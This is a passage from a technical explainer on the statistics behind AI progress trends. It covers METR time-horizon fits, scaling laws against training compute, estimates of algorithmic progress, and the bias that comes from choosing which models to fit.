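The second row is the strangest, because improving the AI model's record shortens its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them, and the fit penalizes those failures heavily. If the curve predicts 99.9% and the AI model passes 90%, the penalty per attempt is about twice what it would be with a prediction of 90%. The failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which reduces the penalty. Nearly all the tasks are shorter than this AI model's horizon, so a shallower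 curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where few tasks constrain it. Removing the failures on short tasks steepens the curve, which cuts the 50% horizon by a quarter and almost doubles the 80% horizon to over two hours.

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked the same way, because the penalty on steep curves (a regularization term in β²) flattened every curve. Most tasks lie beyond a weak AI model's horizon, so flattening its curve moved the 50% point to the left instead.

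METR then tried other curves. One capped success at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Others had thicker tails or assumed no particular shape. For recent AI models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope (β) for every AI model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

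The private-task result depends on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five research-engineering tasks. On one of these, the pass rate rose from 0% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

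Noise in the human times is harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Very long recorded times are therefore more likely to be overestimates, which exaggerates the horizons of AI models that solve those tasks. Capping task lengths at eight hours cut recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

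METR can't remove the noise from its data, so it estimated the effect of the noise by adding more, a technique called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the horizon each time and drew a curve through the results. It then extended the curve back to zero noise. This adjustment shortens the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%. The same curve implies that doubling the noise variance lengthens the horizon by about 57%, but in the simulations the change ranged from zero to an increase of 150%. The adjustment also depends on extending the curve beyond the data, and METR warns against relying on the exact numbers.

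After the noise adjustment, four different success curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a much closer agreement than before. Most of the alternatives stayed inside METR's confidence intervals. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

Most of these choices flatten the trend, because they shorten the newest horizons and leave the older ones nearly unchanged. They affect a trend fitted to the past year far more than one fitted to the past three. For example, cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the 40% that Opus 4.6 lost on private tasks would raise the doubling time from 151 to about 160 days in the five-model example, but from 120 to 172 days in the fit to the four AI models from 2025.

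### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's standard logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and let the data determine its shape:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ t).

The function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI models, can be curved but never decreases. METR had been wary of splines because it had too few tasks to estimate them, and separate splines for each AI model did no better than its simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian used a single f for all 26 AI models, so every result helps determine it. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, which could differ from what its length suggests, and allowed for similarities within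 task families.

The estimated f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In the worked example, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. About 3.1 of those doublings were below 30 minutes, so almost half of the rise on the chart was in a range where longer tasks were barely more difficult.

To see whether the bend was real, they split the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They scored the predictions using four measures of accuracy, two of which directly test the 50% and 80% horizons, and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both versions beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 combinations of measure and weighting. The shared-slope curve was a fair baseline because it had beaten METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12.

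Most of the improvement comes from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the curves almost coincide. For most individual AI models, the data are consistent with the spline predicting no better, and the evidence that it predicts better is convincing only when all 26 models are pooled.

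Their most surprising finding partly supports METR's chart. When they rescaled the ability scores and plotted them over METR's horizons, the two series were nearly identical, with an R-squared of 0.996. Abilities are measured in log-odds, so a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. METR's logarithmic axis seems to work quite well as a scale of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. A tenfold rise on the chart may represent steady progress in ability even if the AI model can't handle tasks ten times as long.

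This may not last. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours. Beyond that point, f could be flat or steep, but a straight-line extension of the trend assumes it is neither.

### Does any axis have equal steps?

The flat stretch is one example of a wider problem. To say that progress is exponential, linear or slowing, an analyst needs a scale on which one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere. Critics argue that no measure of AI capability has this property. On this view, the ECI's linear trend and the time horizon's exponential trend describe the same progress on different scales, and neither shape is a property of AI itself.

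The way the scales are built gives this argument considerable support. METR found that it could estimate an AI model's horizon from its overall success rate on the suite alone, usually to within 25% of the full method's result. The horizon is therefore close to a test score expressed as a length of time, with equal gains in score multiplying the horizon by the same factor.

Treating capability as proportional to minutes also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and Opus 4.6 reached 719, so that one update would have added more capability than all AI research before it. On the logarithmic axis, the same step is 1.2 doublings, which seems like an ordinary good release.

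Part of the exponential may come from how widely human completion times vary, rather than from AI. In one of METR's experiments, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software issues as the code's maintainers, who knew it well, though few would call the maintainers 18 times as capable. If modest differences in skill and familiarity produce such large differences in completion time, a tenfold longer horizon may also reflect a modest difference in capability.

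The ECI has the same problem, even though it is linear. Epoch AI says a 10-point jump should, in theory, be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but this equality comes from the S-curve in the equation. With the S-curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the two gains equal. It predicted held-out scores about as well, so the benchmark data hardly favour either one.

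People's impressions don't settle whether the scale's units are equal either. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 is about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 is about 1 unit above GPT-4, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. The paper suggests that the later jump felt smaller because more models were released in between, and that the early scores are based on little data. The units may also be unequal.

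The tests also change along with the AI models. Benchmark makers mostly write tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones did, steady progress can look like acceleration. The ECI's adjustable slopes correct for this only if every benchmark follows the same basic S-curve. The same problem could distort both the ECI and the time horizon, so a speed-up that appears in both is weaker confirmation than it seems.

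One reply is that a scale can be useful even if its steps aren't equal. A four-hour time horizon means that an AI model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take an expert four hours, which someone could test on new tasks. An ECI score of 150 has no such meaning outside its own scale. METR defends the time horizon as an intuitive comparison with people but warns against overgeneralizing from it. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can automate.

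Epoch AI replies that relative changes in slope are informative even though absolute slopes are not. This is true with respect to the choice of zero and unit, which does not affect the ratio of two slopes. But the ratio can still mislead if a point represents more capability in some parts of the scale than in others. A trend that rises from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next has doubled its pace only if a point represents the same gain in capability above 140 as below it.

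Comparisons over the same stretch of the scale are much safer. At 14 points a year, reasoning AI models would take 8.6 months to go from 140 to 150, while non-reasoning models, at 6 points a year, would take 20 months. Reasoning models would still cover that distance 2.3 times as fast if an analyst converted the two levels to minutes, logits or any other unit that preserves their order.

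## How are scores fitted against training compute?

Most of the trends so far plot scores against dates. Fitting scores against training compute adds a difficulty. Compute has risen over time, so a single line can't separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods.

### The power law and its halving multiple

For an error rate E and training compute C, the power law is

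E = kC^(−α).

Taking logarithms gives log E = log k − α log C, a straight line with slope −α. Doubling compute multiplies the error rate by 2^(−α), and halving the error rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. For the invented AI models P, Q and R, α was 0.30, so each halving took about ten times as much compute.

If α is 0.1, halving the error rate takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes ln 1,024 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 years.

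| α | Fall in error rate per doubling of compute | Compute multiple that halves the error rate | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | about 1 million | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 1,024 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 32 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 18.8% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 4 | 0.9 |

The multiple is very sensitive to α. An α of 0.09 gives about 2,200 and an α of 0.11 gives about 550, so a 10% error in α changes the estimated compute needed for a halving by a factor of about two.

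The log-linear fit, score = a + b log₁₀ C, is easier to interpret because b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. If b is 10 and compute grows fivefold a year, the score rises by 10 × log₁₀ 5, or about 7 points, a year. Like a straight line fitted against dates, this fit eventually predicts scores above 100%.

An S-curve in the logarithm of compute avoids that. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses one for reinforcement learning, in which an AI model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The pass rate R is

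R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the level at which the curve flattens, Cₘ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 16 times if B is 1 and 256 times if B is 0.5.

Each of the simpler fits approximates a different part of this curve. Well above Cₘ, the remaining gap to the ceiling is about (A − R₀)(Cₘ/C)^B, a power law with α = B. Near Cₘ, the curve is almost straight against ln C, with a slope of B(A − R₀)/4. Two analysts could therefore find different shapes on the same benchmark if one had data mostly from strong AI models and the other mostly from middling ones.

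### AI models trained the same way

The slope of scores against training compute is easiest to interpret if the AI models differ only in size and length of training. For this reason, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used the Pythia family in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). The family has eight models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and researchers can also test copies saved partway through training. The models and saved copies together cover about five orders of magnitude of compute.

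Training compute was estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (pieces of text). The largest model, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took an estimated 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion = 2.16 × 10²² FLOP.

They tested the AI models on 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. They then fitted a power law with an added constant:

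−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀C^(−α).

On GSM8K, α rose from about 0.12 to 0.375 as the number of allowed attempts increased to 10,000. The factor by which compute must grow to halve the second term therefore fell from about 300 to about 6. The AI models and problems stayed the same, so α depends on the scoring rule as well as on what is being tested.

The constant E₀ was harder to estimate. With few attempts allowed, it was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e⁻², or 14% (assuming natural logarithms). When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced C with separate terms for N and D, the constant was 3.87, which implies a maximum pass rate of 2%.

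The version with separate terms explains where the compute law comes from. Suppose error has one part proportional to N^(−β) and another proportional to D^(−γ). If developers always divide compute optimally between parameters and tokens, error falls with compute at an exponent of βγ/(β + γ). With β = γ = 0.3, that exponent is only 0.15, because a hundredfold increase in compute allows only a tenfold increase in both parameters and tokens. An AI model whose developer chose a worse split has an error above the curve, so differences in how developers divide compute add scatter to a fit even if their algorithms are identical.

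Schaeffer and colleagues tested forecasts by predicting the largest AI model's result from the results of models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful only if the model with the most training compute in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, or about a thirtieth when they allowed 10,000 attempts. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases a hundredfold in less than three years.

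Even within that range, with 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts of −log(pass rate) were off by about 10%. For an AI model with a true pass rate of 5%, that error would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. A third fit replaced compute with the probability that an AI model assigns to a correct reference solution. Its parameters stayed stable over five orders of magnitude of compute, but its forecasts were no better overall.

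The reinforcement-learning study made similar checks within single training runs. It measured pass rates on 1,000 problems kept out of training and excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) from the fits, which made them more stable. For an AI model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

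Those forecasts extend the data by factors of only 2 and 2.8. They may also be easy tests, because an S-curve changes little near its ceiling. If B is 1 and a run has reached 80% of its total gain, doubling compute raises that to only 89%.

The fitted ceilings are still useful for comparing training methods. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. The study also found that methods that do better with little compute can do worse with a lot, so an analyst who compared only short runs could choose the wrong method.

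### AI models from different makers

Fits that combine models from different developers have a longer history. Thompson and colleagues fitted error rates against compute in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), and Owen studied language benchmarks in 2024. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues cite Owen's work as evidence that scores roughly follow an S-curve as compute grows, and are especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve.

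AI models from different makers differ in their data, algorithms and release dates as well as their compute, so a line fitted to their scores doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Later researchers dealt with this by studying single model families, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, or by adding the release date to the fit.

### Why time and compute are hard to tell apart

Suppose a measure of performance y depends on both:

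y = a + b ln C + ct.

Here b is the gain from using more compute with unchanged methods, and c is the yearly gain at fixed compute. If ln C rises by g each year, the slope of y against time alone is bg + c, so a trend over time shows only the combined effect. A line against compute alone has a slope of b + c/g, which makes compute look more effective than it is.

P, Q and R show the problem in its purest form. Each had ten times the compute of the one before and came out a year later, and the error rate halved each time. For error rates, the joint fit is

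log₁₀ E = a − α log₁₀ C − ct,

and these three AI models show only that α + c = 0.30. Larger training runs could explain all of the progress, or better methods could, and measuring the scores more precisely wouldn't help.

An AI model that breaks the pattern makes it possible to separate the effect of better methods from that of compute. Suppose S came out in January 2026, like R, but took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train, like Q, and has an error rate of 16%. Q's error rate was 20%, so a year of better methods at fixed compute lowered log₁₀ E by log₁₀(20/16) = 0.097. That leaves 0.204 for α, so about a third of each year's progress came from better methods and two-thirds from compute.

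Researchers usually express the effect of better methods as a reduction in the compute needed. To keep E constant, log₁₀ C has to fall by c/α each year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^(c/α), which here is 10^(0.097/0.204), or about 3. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although better training data also contribute to it. An AI model's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by the total factor by which the compute needed has fallen.

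Because the saving depends on the ratio of two estimates, a small measurement error can change it a lot.

| Error rate of S | c | α | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.125 | 0.176 | 5.1-fold |
| 16% | 0.097 | 0.204 | 3.0-fold |
| 17% | 0.071 | 0.230 | 2.0-fold |

With many AI models, least squares can estimate α and c together. However, a correlation of r between log compute and release date multiplies the standard errors of both by 1/√(1 − r²), which is 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 7.1 when r is 0.99. The two errors also tend to go in opposite directions, so a fit that underestimates α usually overestimates c, and both errors raise c/α.

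### The 8-month estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), made the best-known estimate of this kind. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better an AI model predicts the next token of a text. Their starting point was an existing formula that relates loss to parameters and tokens, to which they added time:

loss = E₀ + A/(Ne^(pt))^α + B/(De^(qt))^β.

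In this equation, better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and data. The equivalent number of parameters grows at rate p and the equivalent amount of data at rate q. Compute is proportional to N times D, so compute efficiency grows at p + q, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(p + q) years. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

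The team collected over 400 language models with published or new results on three collections of text. About 231 had all the necessary information, and limiting each paper to three models removed about 50 more. The team compared around 90 versions of the fit by repeatedly leaving out one model and predicting its loss from a fit to the rest. The preferred version had an R-squared of about 0.91 on the models left out.

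Ho and colleagues' main result is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The interval around that figure differs between the earlier version of their paper and the one published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

| Version | Preferred fit | Several fits combined | Interval in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
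| Earlier version | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 5 to 14 months (95%) |
| NeurIPS version | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) | 2 to 22 months (90%) |

The interval in the abstract widened mainly because the earlier abstract gives the interval for the preferred fit, while the NeurIPS abstract gives the one for all the fits combined. The NeurIPS paper labels the combined interval as 90% in the abstract and 95% in the main text. An interval that includes the choice of fit better reflects the uncertainty here, since several versions predicted the held-out results about equally well. A halving time of 2 to 22 months means that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 1.5 and 64 per year.

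Some subsets of the data are too sparse to support any estimate. When the team left out transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, the 90% interval ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, so the remaining data were not enough to establish that efficiency had improved.

The 2024 paper concludes that compute contributed more than algorithms. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by an estimated factor of about 22,000, while the compute actually used grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. In a separate calculation, which averages each factor's contribution over different orders of adding the factors, compute accounts for 60–95% of the improvement. But the team never observed a saving of even 10,000-fold in its data, and it warns that the two contributions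 are hard to separate because larger training runs and better algorithms arrived together.

### Newer estimates and why they disagree

In their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues avoided estimating both effects from the same data. They first used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four AI models trained the same way, to find how capability rises with compute:

capability = k ln C + b.

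The average k was 0.168, or 0.39 capability units per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have required about 500 times as much compute if methods had not changed. With k held at this value, b, the quality of the methods, was calculated for other AI models. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

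The main weakness is that k is estimated from only 12 AI models. If frontier capability rises by s a year and the logarithm of compute by g, then b rises by s − kg, and the yearly saving in compute is e^(s/k − g), so a lower k makes the saving much larger. The last column below uses this formula with the paper's frontier trend (0.55 units a year) and fivefold yearly compute growth.

| Family used for k | k | Published yearly saving (95% interval) | Saving from the formula |
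|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 3-fold |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 20-fold |

The simple formula roughly reproduces the published results, so most of the difference between the rows comes from k. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates for 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by one calculation and about 60-fold by another, halving every 2.9 or 2 months. The post combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, it draws a line through the AI models that reached the score with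 less compute than any earlier model.

The results range from a 2-fold yearly saving at a score of 50 to a 30,000-fold yearly saving at 45. The 16-fold figure is the median over all the scores. The higher figure, 57-fold before rounding, is a weighted average of the logarithms. Leaving out the score of 45 would reduce that average to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary of these data.

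At a score of 45, the first AI model on the line was xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used about a tenth of the compute by estimate. According to the post, methods did not improve tenfold in that week. But with Grok 3 removed, the compute needed to reach that score still falls by a factor of over 3,000 a year, so Grok 3 doesn't explain the whole anomaly.

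Two models from the same maker also suggest fast progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher on benchmarks and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed for a given score would fall about 40-fold a year, although one pair can't establish a trend.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
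| Ho and colleagues, 2025, using Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, using the least compute at each level | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 across scores |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 across scores |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI's also includes later training and distillation, in which a smaller AI model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities but took 3% of the compute to train. Distillation lets a company catch up with less compute, but it is little evidence of how much compute is needed to reach that level for the first time.

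MIRI also uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, but the training compute figure excludes the compute used to answer questions. Part of the measured reduction in training compute may therefore be a shift of compute from training to answering.

The apparent importance of better algorithms also depends on the chosen level of performance. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains that early AI models can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem less important. For a hard target, early models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

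A new method can also change the slope of scores against compute, but the formulas above assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If savings grow with scale, developers can increase them by using an existing method in a larger training run. A joint regression would count that increase as progress over time.

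The joint regression also assumes that all makers have equally good methods on any given date. If those with more compute also have better methods, the fit overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If makers with little compute compensate with better methods, the fit underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the 2024 estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

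*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources give nearly the same halving times: 8 months from the 2024 estimate, 6 from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ from falling prices for using AI models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's review puts the saving across all stages of training at about 10-fold a year, and its 80% range of 2 to 50 is a better guide than any of the central estimates.

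### When compute itself is uncertain

Release dates are usually known to within a few weeks, but researchers often have to estimate training compute. Ordinary least squares assumes that the horizontal values are exact. Suppose the analyst has x + u instead of the true log compute x, where u is a random error unrelated to x or to the AI model's performance. In a large sample, the fitted slope is then

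fitted slope = true slope × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)).

Errors in the training compute estimates spread the points out horizontally without changing their heights, which flattens the fitted line. This effect is called attenuation.

Suppose estimates of log₁₀ C have a typical error of 0.3, which is a factor of two. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, which is a factor of ten, the fitted slope shrinks by only 8%. If the AI models are all near the frontier and the standard deviation is 0.4, the slope shrinks by 36%. A true α of 0.1 would then be estimated as 0.064, and the estimated increase in compute needed to halve the error rate would rise from about 1,000-fold to about 50,000-fold.

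Adding release date to the regression makes attenuation worse, because date explains much of the variation in compute. The regression can estimate the effect of compute only from the remaining variation, so (1 − r²)Var(x) replaces Var(x) in the formula, where r is the correlation between date and compute. If x has a standard deviation of 1, its error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and r = 0.9, the fitted α is 68% of its true value. The date coefficient then includes some of the effect of compute, so algorithmic progress seems faster than it is.

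If compute grows tenfold a year and the true values are those from the example with S, the fitted α is 0.139 instead of 0.204 and the fitted c is 0.163 instead of 0.097. The compute needed for a given score then appears to fall 15-fold a year, when it actually falls 3-fold.

MIRI's approach has a different problem. It picks the AI model with the lowest estimated compute at each level, so it tends to select estimates that are too low. Suppose ten AI models all took the same compute to train and each estimate has a typical error of a factor of two. The lowest estimate will then be almost three times too low on average. As more AI models reach a given score, the lowest estimate can keep falling through estimation error alone. An early version of the post reported that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, because the estimates for a few AI models were wrong.

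An analyst who knows the size of the errors can correct for attenuation by dividing the fitted slope by the fraction in the formula, or by using SIMEX, as METR did for human task times. Neither method fixes compute estimates that are consistently too low, for instance because they leave out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher.

### Few AI models have both measurements

Public records seldom include both training compute and capability for the same AI model, which is the most basic limit on fitting one against the other. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked 62 selected AI models using evidence available up to 12 August 2026 and found that only seven had both a training-compute estimate and a METR 50% time horizon.

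| Type of AI model | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

(Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight AI model, while the makers of closed ones keep theirs private.)

None of the closed AI models from 2026 in Costa's sample had a compute estimate, though the sample isn't a complete list of releases. A fit of time horizons against compute therefore has to leave out the leading closed models of 2026 or rely on guesses about their compute. Open-weight models do have scores on other benchmarks, so the efficiency studies could use them.

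A line can be fitted to seven AI models, but seven are far too few to separate the effect of compute from that of time. A joint regression with a constant and two slopes would leave four degrees of freedom, and the seven models are clustered in time. Costa warns against assuming that compute figures are missing at random, because whether they are public depends on the developer, the release date and whether the model is open. For example, if the closed models with unpublished compute were more efficient than the others, leaving them out would make progress in training methods look slower than it was.

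## Which models belong in the fit?

A line through all releases shows how fast the typical AI model is improving. A line through the record-holders shows how fast the best available one is improving. The slopes can differ a lot, as in the list that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Year | Releases listed | Best ECI | Median ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 126.2 | 104.4 |
| 2024 | 62 | 142.7 | 122.5 |
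| 2025 | 60 | 155.1 | 142.1 |

The best score rose by about 14 points a year and the median by about 19. Part of the difference comes from a change in which models are listed. In 2023, 18 of the 50 model names include a size of 7 billion parameters or less, and in 2025 none do. According to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the organisation prioritizes frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. A line fitted to "all releases" is therefore also fitted to a selection of models, and changing that selection changes its slope.

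Small AI models rarely set records, so a fit to record-holders mostly avoids this problem.

### Epoch's four preparations

In its April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways.

| Preparation | What enters the fit | Bias it reduces | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at release | AI models that beat every earlier one | Changes in the number of small or cheap AI models | Favours lucky measurements |
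| Named releases | Main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Selecting AI models by their scores | Depends on what companies choose to number |
| Daily best | The highest score so far, on every day | Extra weight for periods with many releases | Frequent releases look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolated | Straight lines between successive records, read off daily | The effect of release frequency | Has no value after the latest record |

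A fit to individual records gives more weight to periods with more records. The September list has one record-holder from 2023, GPT-4, and four from the first half of 2026. A fit to daily values gives each day the same weight but introduces a subtler error.

Suppose the best achievable score starts at zero and rises by 12 points a year. Developers release one AI model at the start of the first year, then one every two months from the start of the second. The best score so far, averaged over all days in the year, is 0 in the first year and 17 in the second, so progress appears to be 17 points a year. This is too high because the record falls far behind the achievable score during the first year's long gap, then catches up when releases become more frequent. Interpolating between the releases gives averages of 6 and 18, which recovers the true 12 points a year.

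Release frequency has changed this much in practice. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

Daily data can also make a fit seem far more certain than it is. A thousand daily values may contain the scores of only 20 AI models, so the usual standard error would be much too small. To test whether its choice of curve was stable, Epoch AI dropped one AI model at a time from the per-release data and a continuous tenth of the series from the daily data. It counted another curve among the best if that curve predicted better in at least 5% of these trials. Its main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

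Fitting a trend to named releases is a useful check on a fit to record-holders, because a disappointing flagship stays in the data. Ten Claude releases on Epoch's September list, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 5, give a slope of 15.6 points a year. Only one of them, Claude Fable 5, set a record, but the slope is close to the 14 points a year for record-holding reasoning models.

### What happens when only records count

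A fit to record scores includes only models that beat the previous best. If progress stopped tomorrow, the fit would get no new points and would keep its slope indefinitely, whereas a plot of the best score to date on each day would flatten. Anyone extending a record trend should also check how long ago the last record was.

Small measurement errors can decide which AI models count as records. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by 0.3 ECI points, although its 90% interval is almost 7 points wide. Re-estimating scores can also change the list of records. In the older table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5.2 is 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three weeks earlier, but on the September list GPT-5.2 is slightly above it.

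The older table also has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 a month later, so it would not be a record-holder in that table. The newer list has separate entries for the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 127.2, and the September version, at 132.7, which makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record-holder.

Choosing the highest score also favours measurements that came out too high. If ten AI models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, or two months of progress at 14 points a year. With two equally capable models, the bias is about 0.8 points. A constant bias raises the line without changing its slope, but a bias that grows as more models compete at the top makes the slope too steep. If the number of equally capable top models rose from two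 to ten over two years, the slope would increase by about 0.7 points a year, a small part of the observed trend.

OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning record-holders, and some of these are variants of much the same system, such as o3 and o3-pro or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If one variant scores unusually well for its date, the other probably will too, so the 13 points contain less information than 13 independent ones would.

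### The statistics of record improvements

Suppose each new AI model were an independent draw from the same distribution. The nth would then have a 1-in-n chance of setting a record, and the expected number of records after n releases would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Epoch's list has 172 AI models released from 2023 to 2025. If their scores had all come from the same distribution, about 6 would have set a record. At least 14 did, so the distribution must have moved upwards.

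*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) makes the same argument using the time between records. A record in the top 10% of attempts takes about ten more attempts to beat. The new record is then in about the top 5%, and beating that takes about twenty. If attempts come at a constant rate, the time between records should grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. In both machine learning and speedrunning, where players try to finish a computer game as fast as possible, it stayed constant or grew slowly.

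The random-draw explanation could still hold if the number of attempts grew exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla object that if both the rate of attempts and the shape of the distribution can vary freely, this explanation can fit any series of records and so explains very little.

They also studied the size of improvements, first in 1,731 speedrunning records and then in 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. For the benchmarks, they converted error rates to logits and fitted

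log(improvement in logits) = α + β log t + random error,

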